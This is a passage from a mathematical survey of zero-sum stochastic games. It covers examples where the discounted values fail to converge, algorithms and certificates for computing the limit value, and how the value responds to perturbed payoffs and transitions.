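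A simpler game of Ziliotto's isolates this cause. It has two open states, with payoffs 0 and 1, and two absorbing states with the same payoffs. In state 0, player 1 chooses a number x between 0 and 1. Play then moves to state 1 with probability x − x², is absorbed with payoff 0 with probability x², and otherwise stays. In state 1, player 2 chooses y under the same rules, with absorption at payoff 1, but y must be 0 or a power of 1/4. The sum to minimise is now about x + λ/x, which is smallest at x = √λ. The value from state 1 tends to 1/2 along λ = 16^(−m) and to 5/9 along λ = 4·16^(−m). Renault gives a short proof for the mirror image, where player 1's choices are restricted instead and the lower limit is at most 4/9. Vigeral had asked whether a limit must exist when a single player controls each state, and this game shows that it need not.

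The transitions in this game are polynomials. Only player 2's action set is unusual, because it consists of infinitely many separate points. *Definable zero-sum stochastic games*, by Jérôme Bolte, Stéphane Gaubert and Guillaume Vigeral, excludes such sets with an o-minimal structure. This is a family of sets, called definable, that contains the solution sets of all polynomial equations. Complements, unions, products and projections of definable sets are also definable, and the definable subsets of the line are exactly the finite unions of intervals and points. Semialgebraic sets form the smallest such family, and some larger ones include the graph of the exponential function. The graph of the sine function on the whole line belongs to none of them, because the function has infinitely many separate zeros.

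If Shapley's equation involves only definable functions, then v_λ is a definable function of λ. A definable function of one variable is monotone on each of finitely many intervals, so each v_λ(s) is monotone near λ = 0. Since it is also bounded, it converges, and its total variation there is the distance to its limit. The Mertens–Neyman strategy depends on this finite variation, so the game also has a uniform value.

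It remains to know when Shapley's equation is definable. Bolte, Gaubert and Vigeral prove that it is for games with definable data in which

- the payoffs and transitions are polynomials, or more generally finite sums of products of a function of x and a function of y,
- one player has finitely many actions, or
- only one player has a choice in each state.

If the action sets are definable and the transitions are polynomials, the values converge for any continuous payoff. This is because polynomials can approximate the payoff, and changing the payoff by at most ε changes every value by at most ε. No such bound holds for changes in the transitions, and both counterexamples use oscillating transitions.

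Outside these cases the question is open, because the value of a game with infinitely many actions can leave the family of functions that defines it. Let both players choose numbers between 0 and 1, with payoff (1+x)(1+yz)/(2(1+xy)²) for a fixed z between 0 and 1. The value is z/(2 ln(1+z)), so a ratio of polynomials produces a logarithm. The three authors turn this into a stochastic game with one open state and the discounted value

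v_λ = λ(e^((1−λ)/2) − 1)/(1−λ).

Puiseux series arguments based on polynomial conditions do not cover this game, but the function is still definable in a larger family and tends to 0. It is not known whether some larger family always suffices.

### A value that converges and a correction that does not

In one-player problems, the difference between v_λ and its limit, divided by λ, converges to one solution of the average-payoff equation as λ tends to 0. With two players, this quotient may not converge even when v_λ does, as a game with two states and no absorption shows.

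In state a, player 1 chooses the probability x of moving to state b and receives x − x². In state b, player 2 chooses the probability y of moving to a, and player 1 receives y² − y. Each player thus gains from moving but pays for haste. Let w(a) and w(b) be the discounted values divided by λ, and write e = 1 − (1−λ)(w(a) − w(b)). Shapley's equation becomes

λw(a) = max over x of (xe − x²) and λw(b) = −max over y of (ye − y²).

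As λ tends to 0, v_λ(a), v_λ(b) and e all tend to 0, and w(a) − w(b) tends to 1. The average-payoff equation requires only that this difference be at least 1, and does not determine the level of w.

If x and y can be any numbers between 0 and 1/2, both maxima equal e²/4, so w(a) tends to 1/2 and w(b) to −1/2. Now restrict y to 0 and the powers of 1/4. When e = 2·4^(−m), player 2 can still use the ideal choice e/2, and w(a) is again close to 1/2. When e = 5·4^(−m), the best available choices are e/5 and 4e/5, which both yield only 4e²/25. Then w(a) is close to

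(1/4)/(1/4 + 4/25) = 25/41,

or about 0.61. Both cases recur for arbitrarily small λ, near 2·16^(−m) and 10.25·16^(−m), so w(a) has no limit.

The same question arises for the discounted Hamilton–Jacobi equation λu_λ + H(x, Du_λ) = c0, whose solutions converge as λ tends to 0 if H is convex in the gradient. A non-convex H can describe two opponents who steer the same point. In the game above, the restricted maximum over y, as a function of e, has infinitely many corners that accumulate at e = 0, and a continuous H can also have such corners. In 2019 Ziliotto gave a one-dimensional example in which H is continuous and large for large gradients but not convex, and u_λ does not converge as λ tends to 0.

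## A formula for the limit value and how to compute it, 2011 to today

In finite games with observed states, v_λ always converges, but knowing this is not enough to compute the limit. Solving the discounted game at λ = 0.01 or λ = 10^(−6) does not show how far v_λ still is from the limit. An algorithm therefore needs a threshold for λ, calculated from the size of the game and the required accuracy, below which v_λ is certain to be close enough. The number of digits in such a threshold grows only polynomially with the number of states in games with perfect information, but can grow exponentially when the players move simultaneously.

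### Purgatory

Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen (2010), in *The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration*, study a guessing game that needs extremely small discount rates. In one version, Dante starts on the lowest of seven terraces. On each terrace, Lucifer secretly chooses heads or tails and Dante guesses. A correct guess takes Dante up one terrace, and a correct guess on the seventh wins the game, for a payoff of 1. Wrongly guessing tails sends him back to the first terrace, and wrongly guessing heads loses the game, for a payoff of 0. With a single terrace, this is Renault's absorbing game.

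Let v_i be the discounted value from terrace i, and let v_8 = 1 stand for winning. Apart from the discount, the matrix game at terrace i has rows (v_{i+1}, 0) and (v_1, v_{i+1}), and its value is

v_{i+1}²/(2v_{i+1} − v_1).

Now let ρ_i = 1 − v_1/v_i, the share of the value that Dante would lose by going back from terrace i to the start. The formula becomes ρ_i = ρ_{i+1}², up to terms of order λ. On the first terrace ρ_1 is 0, so the discount matters there, and it gives ρ_2 ≈ √λ. Taking the square root six more times leads to

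1 − v_1 ≈ λ^(1/128).

The limit value is 1, but v_1 is only about 0.13 at λ = 10^(−8) and 0.44 at λ = 10^(−32). It reaches 0.9 near λ = 10^(−128). Each additional terrace doubles the number of digits required for λ.

Iterating Shapley's equation without a discount, starting from 0, has the same problem. After t rounds, the result is Dante's value when he must win within t guesses. With N terraces, the number of rounds needed to get past any fixed positive payoff can be doubly exponential in N. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen proved the same for strategy iteration. In the seven-terrace game, they found that the strategy it produced guaranteed Dante 0.134 after 10,000 rounds and 0.248 after 100 million.

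### Recursive bisection

Other early algorithms expressed the limit value in a logical statement about real numbers and used a general procedure to decide whether such statements are true. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Rupak Majumdar and Thomas Henzinger used this approach in *Stochastic Limit-Average Games are in EXPTIME* (2008) to show that exponential time is enough. But the running time remained exponential even if the number of states was fixed and only the number of actions grew.

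Hansen, Koucký and colleagues (2012), in *Exact Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games*, first presented in 2011, gave the first algorithm that runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of states. For a discounted game, the algorithm picks one state and guesses its value, z. It then ends the game with payoff z whenever play reaches that state. This leaves a game with one state fewer, which it solves by the same method. Inserting the results into the matrix at the chosen state gives a new value for that state. The guess was too low if the new value is above z and too high if it is below, so each comparison halves the range of possible values.

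The values inside the recursion are usually irrational, so the computer has to approximate them closely enough to compare them correctly. This requires a bound on how close a value can be to a fraction without being equal to it. Hansen and colleagues derive one from the degree of a polynomial that has the value as a root. For a discounted game with N states and m actions per player in each state, the degree is at most (2m+5)^N.

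To find the limit value to within ε, they solve the discounted game at the rate

λ_ε = ε^(τ·m^(O(N²))),

where τ is the number of binary digits in the payoffs and probabilities. The notation O(N²) means at most a constant times N², but the theorems they rely on do not specify the constant, so the algorithm itself contains an unknown number. The running time is a polynomial whose degree is of order N^(O(N²)), and they called a better dependence on N "a very interesting open problem".

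### One equation for each initial state

Shapley's equation links the values of all the states. In 2019, Attia and Oliu-Barton found a separate equation for each one. Let both players use pure stationary strategies i and j, with transition matrix Q(i,j) and payments g(i,j). By Cramer's rule, as in the proof of Blackwell's theorem, the discounted payoff from state k is a ratio of determinants,

Δ^k(i,j)/Δ^0(i,j).

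Here Δ^0(i,j) is the determinant of I − (1−λ)Q(i,j), and Δ^k(i,j) is the determinant after λg(i,j) replaces column k. As i and j run through all pure stationary strategies, these numbers fill two matrices, Δ^k and Δ^0, with one row for each strategy of player 1 and one column for each strategy of player 2. Attia and Oliu-Barton proved that v_λ(k) is the only number z for which

val(Δ^k − zΔ^0) = 0.

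The value of the matrix of ratios is the value of a different game, in which each player draws one pure stationary strategy at the start and keeps it forever. In the stochastic game, a player can randomize again at every visit to a state. In Renault's absorbing game, the ratios are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the matrix has value 1/2, while the stochastic game has discounted value 1/(1+√λ).

Determinants allow for this because each row of I − (1−λ)Q depends on the mixed action in only one state, and a determinant is linear in each row. If player 1 uses a stationary strategy x against a pure stationary strategy j, then Δ^0(x,j) is a weighted average of the numbers Δ^0(i,j), where the weight of i is the product of the probabilities that x gives to the actions in i. Δ^k(x,j) is the average of the numbers Δ^k(i,j) with the same weights. The payoff of x against j is therefore a ratio of two averages, which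 generally differs from the average of the ratios.

Now let x be optimal for player 1 at discount rate λ. For every j, the ratio Δ^k(x,j)/Δ^0(x,j) is at least v_λ(k). Since the denominator is positive,

Δ^k(x,j) − v_λ(k)Δ^0(x,j) ≥ 0.

So at z = v_λ(k), player 1 can secure at least 0 in the matrix game Δ^k − zΔ^0 by mixing its rows with the weights given by x. The same argument for player 2 shows that the value is at most 0, so the value is 0. No other z gives the value 0, because every entry of Δ^0 is at least λ^|K|, where |K| is the number of states, so raising z by h lowers every entry of Δ^k − zΔ^0, and hence the value, by at least hλ^|K|.

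### The limit value as a change of sign

For small λ these determinants can be tiny, and val(Δ^k − zΔ^0) may tend to 0 for every z. Dividing by λ^|K| restores the scale. Define

F(z) = limit of λ^(−|K|) val(Δ^k − zΔ^0) as λ tends to 0.

For a fixed z, the entries of Δ^k − zΔ^0 are polynomials in λ, so its value is a single ratio of polynomials near λ = 0, as for the perturbed matrix games M(ε). The limit F(z) therefore exists, though it may be plus or minus infinity. Where F is finite, it falls by at least h when z rises by h, so it changes sign at exactly one point w. If z is below w, F(z) is positive, so val(Δ^k − zΔ^0) is positive and v_λ(k) is above z for all small λ. Similarly, v_λ(k) is below z for all small λ if z is above w. The discounted values therefore converge to w. This proves convergence again, using only Shapley–Snow kernels and the fact that a nonzero polynomial has finitely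 many roots.

The Big Match has three states, the open one and two absorbing ones with payoffs 1 and 0. Each player has a choice only in the open state, so the matrices are 2×2. From the open state, Δ^k − zΔ^0 is λ² times

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1−z | −z |
| B | −λz | λ(1−z) |

The second row has an additional factor λ because play stays in the open state after B. For z between 0 and 1, the value is

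λ³(1−2z)/(1+λ).

It is 0 only at z = 1/2, whatever λ is. Dividing by λ³ and letting λ tend to 0 gives F(z) = 1 − 2z, which changes sign at 1/2.

In Renault's absorbing game, the matrix is λ² times the one with rows (−λz, 1−z) and (1−z, −z), and for z between 0 and 1 its value is

λ²((1−z)² − λz²)/(2 − (1−λ)z).

Setting this to 0 gives z = 1/(1+√λ), as expected. Dividing instead by λ³ and letting λ tend to 0 gives the limit F(z), which is +∞ for z < 1, −1 at z = 1 and −∞ for z > 1. F changes sign at the limit value, 1, but is never 0, which is why the theorem is stated in terms of a sign change rather than a root.

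In every absorbing game, rows that differ only in the actions chosen in absorbing states are identical, and so are columns. Removing the duplicates leaves a matrix no larger than the one in Shapley's equation. Attia and Oliu-Barton show that F is then the function Kohlberg used in 1974 to characterize the value of these games. The matrices grow quickly with the number of non-absorbing states. For example, ten such states with three actions per player give 3^10 = 59,049 rows and as many columns.

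The equation for v_λ also holds if the action sets are infinite but compact and the payoffs and transitions are continuous. The formula for the limit does not extend to all such games, since Vigeral's four-state game has no limit value. With infinitely many actions there is no finite list of kernels, and F(z) may not exist.

### Bisection at an explicit discount rate

*New algorithms for solving stochastic games* (Oliu-Barton, 2018) turns the formula into an algorithm. When all payoffs and probabilities are multiples of 1/N between 0 and 1, the algorithm starts with the interval from 0 to 1, takes its midpoint z, and uses a linear program to find the sign of val(Δ^k − zΔ^0) at one small discount rate. The sign shows which half to keep, and r rounds determine the limit value to within 2^(−r).

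Let d be the number of pure stationary strategies of the player who has fewer, and let bit(p) be the number of binary digits of p. The discount rate is

λ_r = 2^(−4|K|d(bit(|K|) + bit(d) + bit(N)) − r|K|d).

Oliu-Barton proves that v_λ is within 2^(−r) of its limit for every λ up to λ_r, from every initial state. The algorithm tests only values of z that are multiples of 2^(−r). By the formula for kernels, the sign of val(Δ^k − zΔ^0) can change only at a root of one of finitely many determinants. Each determinant is a polynomial in λ of degree at most |K|d and, after scaling, has integer coefficients of bounded size. Cauchy's bound, which also gives the thresholds for perfect information, rules out roots between 0 and λ_r, so the sign is the same at λ_r and at every smaller discount rate.

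The threshold must cover the worst game of a given size, so it is far smaller than necessary for most games. Renault's absorbing game has |K| = 3, d = 2 and N = 1, which gives λ_r = 2^(−120−6r). For an accuracy of 1/128, this is about 10^(−49), although λ = 1/16,129 is small enough. In the Big Match, which has the same dimensions, any λ works. For the seven-terrace Purgatory and an accuracy of 1/16, the formula gives 2^(−64,512), while about 2^(−512) is small enough. However, the 512 also doubles with each added terrace, so no sharper analysis can remove the exponential growth in the threshold's number of digits.

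The running time is polynomial in |K|, r, log N and the numbers of pure stationary strategies. If each player has p actions in each state, each has p^|K| such strategies, so the time is exponential in the number of states but polynomial in the number of actions when the number of states is fixed. The earlier algorithm was doubly exponential in the number of states. Oliu-Barton's bound on the number of digits in λ is of order p^|K|, compared with p^(O(|K|²)) before.

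The algorithm can also return the limit value exactly. This value is a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients and degree at most d, and a method of Ravi Kannan, Arjen Lenstra and László Lovász recovers the polynomial from a sufficiently accurate approximation of the value. The output is the polynomial and an interval that contains the limit value but no other root. For example, z² − 2 and the interval from 1 to 2 specify √2. *Shapley-Snow kernels, multiparameter eigenvalue problems and stochastic games* gives another exact method, which first constructs a finite set of candidates that must include the limit value. These candidates are the real roots of explicit polynomials.

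### Answers that are easy to check

In *Concurrent Stochastic Games with Stateful-discounted and Parity Objectives* (2024), Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues give each group of states its own discount rate and let the rates tend to 0 one after another. Parity games are a special case, as they are with Gimbert and Zielonka's rates for perfect information. Their algorithm takes exponential time, but the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions. In the best earlier algorithm for parity games with simultaneous moves, the exponent grew linearly with the number of actions.

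All these algorithms become slow when there are many states. Asadi and Chatterjee proved in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (November 2026) that a correct approximation of the limit value always has a short certificate, which a computer can check in polynomial time. They work with discount rates of the form 2^(−2^B) and write every number as a sum of a few signed powers of 2, with the exponents in binary. For example, 1/2 − 2^(−1,000,000) needs a million binary digits when written out, but only a few dozen in this form. A computer can add, multiply and compare such numbers exactly without writing them out.

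The certificate contains near-optimal stationary strategies for the discounted game and bounds on what they guarantee. Suppose it states that player 1's strategy guarantees L(s) from each state s. To check this, the computer verifies that, for every state s and every action of player 2,

L(s) ≤ λ·(expected payment) + (1−λ)·(expected L at the next state).

Adding up this inequality over all stages, as in the proof of Shapley's theorem, shows that the strategy guarantees L(s). A second set of bounds gives the corresponding guarantee for player 2, and the value lies between the two guarantees. Checking these bounds takes only one round, while iterating Shapley's equation on Purgatory can take an extremely large number of rounds.

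The difficult part of the proof is to show that short bounds exist, because rounding the values can violate the inequality. In Purgatory with λ = 10^(−128), the value from the second terrace exceeds the value from the first by only about 10^(−64). After rounding to 50 decimal places the two are equal, so Dante has nothing to gain from the first terrace to offset the risk of losing. Asadi and Chatterjee instead sort the values and round the gaps between them, keeping a few significant binary digits of each gap, however small it is. They first shrink the gaps slightly, the lower ones more than the higher ones, which makes L a convex function of the true value. A convex function of an average is at most the average of the function, so the inequality still holds after rounding.

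The approximation problem therefore belongs to TFNP, the class of search problems that always have a solution and whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Earlier methods could check a proposed strategy only with an oracle, a hypothetical device that solves any problem in NP in one step. Deciding whether the limit value is clearly above or below a given number is now known to be in NP ∩ coNP, like the corresponding problem for deterministic games with perfect information. Finding a certificate may still take exponential time.

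The problem appears to be harder without a margin of error. Asadi and Chatterjee show that deciding whether the limit value is at least 1/2 is as hard as PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether a short sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, starting from 0 and 1, produces a positive number. Repeated squaring can make such a number far too long to write down. The result holds even if each player has two actions and the transitions are deterministic. In their construction, states of the game are used to do the arithmetic. Both players must randomize in the states used to multiply two numbers.

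### From values to strategies

In a discounted game, each player can find a good strategy by inserting good approximations of the values into Shapley's equation and solving the resulting matrix games. Errors can grow by a factor of 1/λ, so the approximations need more digits than λ itself. For a fixed number of states, Hansen and colleagues compute exactly optimal stationary strategies in polynomial time.

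Rounding a strategy must preserve the relative sizes of its small probabilities. In the Big Match, when the true discount rate is λ, the strategy for rate 1.01λ guarantees player 1 about 0.4975. The strategy for rate 2λ guarantees only 1/3, even if the strategies for λ and 2λ both play T with probability below 10^(−50).

Using the limit values alone can lead to a bad strategy. In Renault's absorbing game, inserting the limit value 1 into Shapley's equation at λ = 0 gives the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0). Player 1's only optimal action in this matrix is T, which is the bad limit strategy again. Hansen and colleagues avoid this by following a 1957 idea of Hugh Everett and replacing the limit value 1 with a slightly lower value, 1 − δ. The rows are then (1−δ, 1) and (1, 0), the optimal probability of B is δ/(1+δ), and the value of the matrix is 1/(1+δ), which is more than 1 − δ. Repeating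 this mixed action at every stage guarantees player 1 at least 1 − δ.

Everett's method works for games in which the players receive nothing until play ends. Near-optimal stationary strategies always exist in these games but may not exist in others. Eilon Solan and Nicolas Vieille published a method in 2010 for computing strategies that are near-optimal in all sufficiently long games, but Attia and Oliu-Barton class it with the algorithms that rely on general decision procedures for the real numbers. Such procedures can in principle also compute limit strategies, because polynomial conditions and a tie-breaking rule determine each probability as a function of λ.

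A strategy that helps certify the limit value may be useless for achieving it. In the Big Match, a certificate can contain the strategy of playing T with probability λ/(1+λ) for one extremely small λ. This strategy guarantees player 1 a payoff of 1/2 at discount rate λ, which helps prove that the limit value is 1/2. But under the average payoff it guarantees only 0, as does every stationary strategy of player 1 in this game.

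## Perturbing a stochastic game while the discount rate vanishes, 2003 to today

Algorithms for the limit value treat the payoffs and transition probabilities of a game as exact. In practice these numbers are estimates, so it matters how much an error of size ε can change the value. For patient players, both ε and the discount rate λ are close to 0, and the effect of the error may depend on which is smaller.

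### A rare move between two states

Suppose that state a pays 0 and state b pays 1 forever. Nobody has a choice, and at each stage play moves from a to b with probability ε. The discounted value v from a satisfies v = (1−λ)(ε + (1−ε)v), so

v = (1−λ)ε/(λ + (1−λ)ε).

| How the parameters vanish | Limit of v |
|---|---|
| ε first, then λ | 0 |
| λ first, then ε | 1 |
| together, with ε = cλ | c/(1+c) |

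If λ is the chance that the game stops after each stage, v is the probability that play reaches b before the game stops. When ε = 0.001, v is about 0.009 at λ = 0.1, 0.5 at λ = 0.001 and 0.99 at λ = 0.00001.

The order of the limits also affects decisions. Suppose a player can either wait in state a or take 1/2 at every stage forever. Waiting is better exactly when ε is above λ/(1−λ), which is about 0.001 for λ = 0.001. Observing N trials without a move from a to b rules out values of ε above about 3/N with 95 per cent confidence. The player therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a move before rejecting waiting, and a more patient player needs more.

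Errors in the payoffs cause less trouble, because changing the payoffs by at most δ changes the value by at most δ, both at every discount rate and in the limit. A strategy within η of optimal is still within η + 2δ of optimal after the change.

### Solan's condition

In *Continuity of the Value in Stochastic Games* (2000), an early version of a 2003 article, Solan used this two-state example to show that the undiscounted value can jump when the transition probabilities change. Solan also proved that no jump occurs if the same transitions are possible before and after the change.

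Like Oliu-Barton's convergence proof, the argument writes the discounted payoff of a pair of stationary strategies as a ratio of two polynomials, here with the transition probabilities as variables too. If all payoffs are positive and one keeps 1−λ as a factor, neither polynomial has a negative term. Each term contains fewer probabilities of moving between different states than there are states. If every such probability changes by a factor between 1−δ and 1+δ, the payoff therefore changes by a factor of at most

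((1+δ)/(1−δ))^(|K|−1),

where |K| is again the number of states. For three states and δ = 0.01, the payoff changes by about 4 per cent at most.

This bound does not involve λ, so a stationary strategy that is optimal for the estimated probabilities at rate λ is nearly optimal for the true ones at the same rate, however small λ is. The two discounted values are close for every λ, so their limits are also close. An older bound by Jerzy Filar and Koos Vrieze allows any change in the transitions, but it contains the factor (1−λ)/λ and becomes useless as λ tends to 0.

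The condition applies only to moves between different states. For every state and pair of actions, if moving to another state was impossible, it must remain impossible. Attia and colleagues point out that a new chance of staying in the same state is allowed, because the chance of staying does not appear separately in the polynomials. In the two-state example, raising ε from 0.010 to 0.011 changes the value by a factor of less than 1.1 at every λ. Raising ε from 0 to 0.001 violates the condition, since no finite factor turns 0 into a positive number.

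*Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) extended the bound to games with a separate discount rate for each state, and from there to parity games. Chatterjee argues that the condition is often realistic because designers of a computer system typically know which variables can change at each step and have to estimate only the probabilities.

Solan's condition guarantees that the value is continuous from every initial state. When new transitions violate the condition, the value may still be continuous from some states. In the Big Match, adding restarts with probability δ leaves the value from the open state at 1/2, but the value from the state with payoff 1 drops from 1 to 1/2 as soon as δ is positive.

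### Three formulas for the rate of change

Continuity does not determine how fast the value changes with ε. Attia and colleagues extended Mills's marginal value, the slope of the value at ε = 0, from matrix games to stochastic games. Their three theorems cover the marginal value at a fixed discount rate λ > 0, its limit as λ tends to 0, and the marginal value of the undiscounted game.

At a fixed λ > 0, the payoffs, the transition probabilities and λ itself may all change linearly with ε. The value v from state k satisfies val(Δ^k − vΔ^0) = 0, where Δ^k and Δ^0 are the matrices of determinants from the formula for the discounted value. Both matrices and v depend on ε, but the equation holds for every small ε, so the slope of its left-hand side is 0. By Mills's theorem, this slope is the value of the matrix of entry-by-entry slopes when both players may use only strategies that are optimal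 at ε = 0. Write val* for this restricted value, and D^k and D^0 for the slopes of Δ^k and Δ^0 at ε = 0. The marginal value is then the only number z for which

val*(D^k − vD^0 − zΔ^0) = 0.

This formula allows the perturbation to create new transitions. In the two-state example, Δ^k = λ(1−λ)ε and Δ^0 = λ(λ + (1−λ)ε). At ε = 0 the value v is 0, so the marginal value z solves λ(1−λ) − zλ² = 0, which gives z = (1−λ)/λ. This is 99 at λ = 0.01 and grows without bound as λ approaches 0.

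The theorem on the limit excludes such cases by assuming that the marginal values stay bounded as λ tends to 0. This holds, for example, if the perturbation leaves λ alone and adds no new transitions between states. The marginal values then converge, and their limit is the only point at which

F(z) = limit of λ^(−|K|) val*(D^k − v_λD^0 − zΔ^0) as λ tends to 0

changes sign. As with the limit value itself, this suggests a bisection algorithm, but nobody has yet found an explicit discount rate at which the sign is sure to be right. The difficulty is that v_λ now appears in the matrix, and v_λ is a Puiseux series rather than a polynomial.

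For the undiscounted game, let v(ε) be the limit value of the game with perturbed payoffs and transitions. Suppose that v(ε) is continuous at ε = 0, which Solan's condition ensures, and that a polynomial P satisfies P(ε, v(ε)) = 0 for all small ε > 0. If the slope of P(ε,z) in z is not 0 at the point (0, v(0)), the marginal value is

−(slope of P in ε)/(slope of P in z), with both slopes taken at that point.

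This is ordinary implicit differentiation. The new part is a finite list of polynomials that must include a suitable P. To build the list, one takes the perturbed game at a positive discount rate λ, forms the determinant of every square submatrix of Δ^k − zΔ^0, and keeps only each determinant's lowest-order coefficient in λ that is not identically 0. The theorem does not cover perturbations in which ε changes the discount rate, because in the square-root game v_λ has slope −∞ at λ = 0.

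### An example with slopes 0 and 1

The limit of the discounted slopes may differ from the slope of the limit value. In an example by Attia and colleagues, player 1 has two actions in state 1 and player 2 never has a choice. Saona Urmeneta (2025) gives the full payoffs in *Robustness of Solutions in Game Theory*.

| Action in state 1 | Payoff now | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | state 1 |
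| Bottom | 0 | state 2, which pays 1+ε forever |

Bottom costs one payment and raises all later payments by ε. The discounted value is therefore

(1−λ)(1+ε) if ε is at least λ/(1−λ), and 1 otherwise.

For any fixed λ > 0, a small enough ε does not make up for the lost payment. The value stays at 1, so its slope at ε = 0 is 0, and the limit of these slopes as λ → 0 is 0. Without discounting, one lost payment does not affect the value, so the value is 1+ε and its slope is 1.

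The value is continuous here and tends to 1 however λ and ε vanish. Only the slope depends on the order of the limits. If ε = cλ with c up to 1, the player prefers Top and the gain divided by ε tends to 0. For larger c, the player prefers Bottom and the ratio tends to 1 − 1/c. At λ = 0.01, the player switches from Top to Bottom at ε = 1/99.

The example is almost as simple as possible. The two slopes agree in every game with a single state, because the value does not depend on λ. They also agree if nobody has a choice and only the payoffs change. The slope is then the average of the payoff changes, weighted by the discounted share of time in each state, and these shares converge. Attia and colleagues leave open exactly when the two slopes agree.

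### The Big Match with perturbed payoffs

In the Big Match, let B pay εg_L against L and 1 + εg_R against R. Suppose that player 2 plays L with probability z. T is then worth z to player 1. If the game from the next stage on is also worth z, B is worth

λ(zεg_L + (1−z)(1+εg_R)) + (1−λ)z.

Setting this equal to z removes λ from the equation and gives

z = (1+εg_R)/(2 + ε(g_R − g_L)).

This is the value for every discount rate, so it is also the limit value. Its slope at ε = 0 is (g_L + g_R)/4. For example, raising the payoff for B against L from 0 to 0.1 raises the value from 0.5 to about 0.526, close to the linear estimate of 0.525.

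The theorem for the undiscounted game leads to the same slope. The determinant of the full 2×2 matrix, reduced to its lowest power of λ, is

P(ε,z) = 1 + εg_R − (2 + ε(g_R − g_L))z.

At ε = 0 and z = 1/2, its slope is (g_L + g_R)/2 in ε and −2 in z, so the marginal value is again (g_L + g_R)/4.

One can also change the single payment that player 1 receives when playing T, without changing the payments after absorption. Let these changes be εh_L against L and εh_R against R. At a fixed λ, the marginal value is then

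(g_L + g_R)/4 + λ(h_L + h_R)/4.

The coefficients are the discounted weights of the four cells under optimal play. Player 1 chooses B at stages that carry half the total weight, and player 2 plays L and R equally at those stages. T occurs at most once, so its payoff has a weight of order λ, which vanishes in the limit.

The two slopes can also agree when v_λ varies with λ. In Bewley and Kohlberg's game with two open states, which pay 1 and −1 under T and L, raising the 1 by ε raises the limit value by about ε/4. For small λ, discounted-optimal play puts half of the total weight on the open states and switches between them so often that each receives a quarter. In this game the determinant that gives P is, up to a constant factor, the square of another polynomial, so its slope in z is 0 and the theorem does not apply to it directly. Attia and colleagues use the square root instead. They do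 not know whether every game has a polynomial that works.

### Which optimal strategies matter

The weights in the Big Match are an instance of a general rule. If only the payoffs change, the marginal value at a fixed λ is

max over x in O_1 of min over y in O_2 of the discounted payoff of x against y in the game with the payoff changes as payoffs,

where O_1 and O_2 are the sets of stationary strategies that are optimal in the unperturbed game at rate λ. Rosenberg and Sorin had already obtained this formula in 2001. As in a matrix game, every limit of player 1's optimal strategies as ε tends to 0 guarantees the marginal value in the restricted game. A payoff change thus selects among the strategies that were optimal before the change, and it has no first-order effect if optimal play never reaches it.

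This explains the slopes 0 and 1 in the example with Top and Bottom. At every positive λ, discounting makes Top the only optimal action in state 1 of the unperturbed game, so play never reaches state 2 and the extra ε there has no effect. Without discounting, both actions are optimal at ε = 0, and the extra ε makes Bottom better. If Bottom paid 1 immediately instead of 0, both actions would be optimal at ε = 0 for every λ. The value would then be 1 + (1−λ)ε, and its slope 1−λ would tend to 1, the slope in the undiscounted game.

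In *Perturbed zero-sum games with applications to stochastic and repeated games*, Altman, Feinberg and colleagues study the selected strategies directly. They show that, for a large class of perturbed matrix games, the solution sets converge to subsets of the solutions of lexicographic games, in which the players rank several payoffs in order of priority. They apply this result to stochastic games where the payoffs and transitions are perturbed and only one player controls the transitions.

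The restriction to optimal strategies does not always carry over to the undiscounted game, because optimal strategies may not exist there. In the Big Match, player 1 has none, although the marginal value exists. Even when the value is smooth, player 1's limit strategy as λ tends to 0 can perform poorly. With the perturbed payoffs for B and any fixed small ε, that strategy is still to play B forever, which earns only εg_L if player 2 always plays L.

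### Errors in the transitions when the horizon is unknown

Solan's bound covers stationary strategies, which are enough if the players know λ. If they know only that the game is long, they may need strategies that depend on the past, which the bound does not cover. Over n stages, a relative error of δ at each stage can change the probability of a history by a factor of (1+δ)^n, which grows without bound as n increases.

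The remaining question, which Neyman poses as an open problem, concerns a sequence of games whose transition probabilities converge to those of a given game, without new transitions. Each game has a uniform value, but the near-optimal strategies, and the horizon from which they work, may depend on the game. Neyman asks whether a single strategy for each player and a single horizon can work for all the games from some point in the sequence on. Neyman also asks for a version in which the same strategies suit all nearby impatient valuations, so that players could be slightly wrong about both the transitions and the stage weights.

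The Mertens–Neyman proof is not enough by itself to settle this. Its margin for error at each stage is of order ελ_t, where ε is now the permitted loss and λ_t is player 1's current discount rate. The simplest bound on the loss from a transition error δ is of order δ per stage, which exceeds the margin once λ_t is small enough.

In the Big Match the answer is yes. The only error Solan's condition allows there is that T sometimes fails to end the game. Suppose this happens with probability at most δ. Player 1 can use the Blackwell–Ferguson counter without knowing δ, leaving the counter at 0 if T fails against L when it is already at 0. An error can hurt player 1 only when player 1 plays T, which happens at most 1/(1−δ) times on average while the game is open. The long-run guarantee therefore falls by at most δ/(1−δ). With M = 99 and δ = 0.01, it is still about 0.485. Player 2 can still hold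 player 1 to at most 1/(2−δ), or about 0.503, by mixing evenly.

Parity games with perfect information are also robust in this sense. Chatterjee proves that for every ε > 0, if the transition errors are small enough, every optimal pure stationary strategy of the original game remains within ε of optimal. Neyman's question was still open in 2026 for general finite stochastic games.
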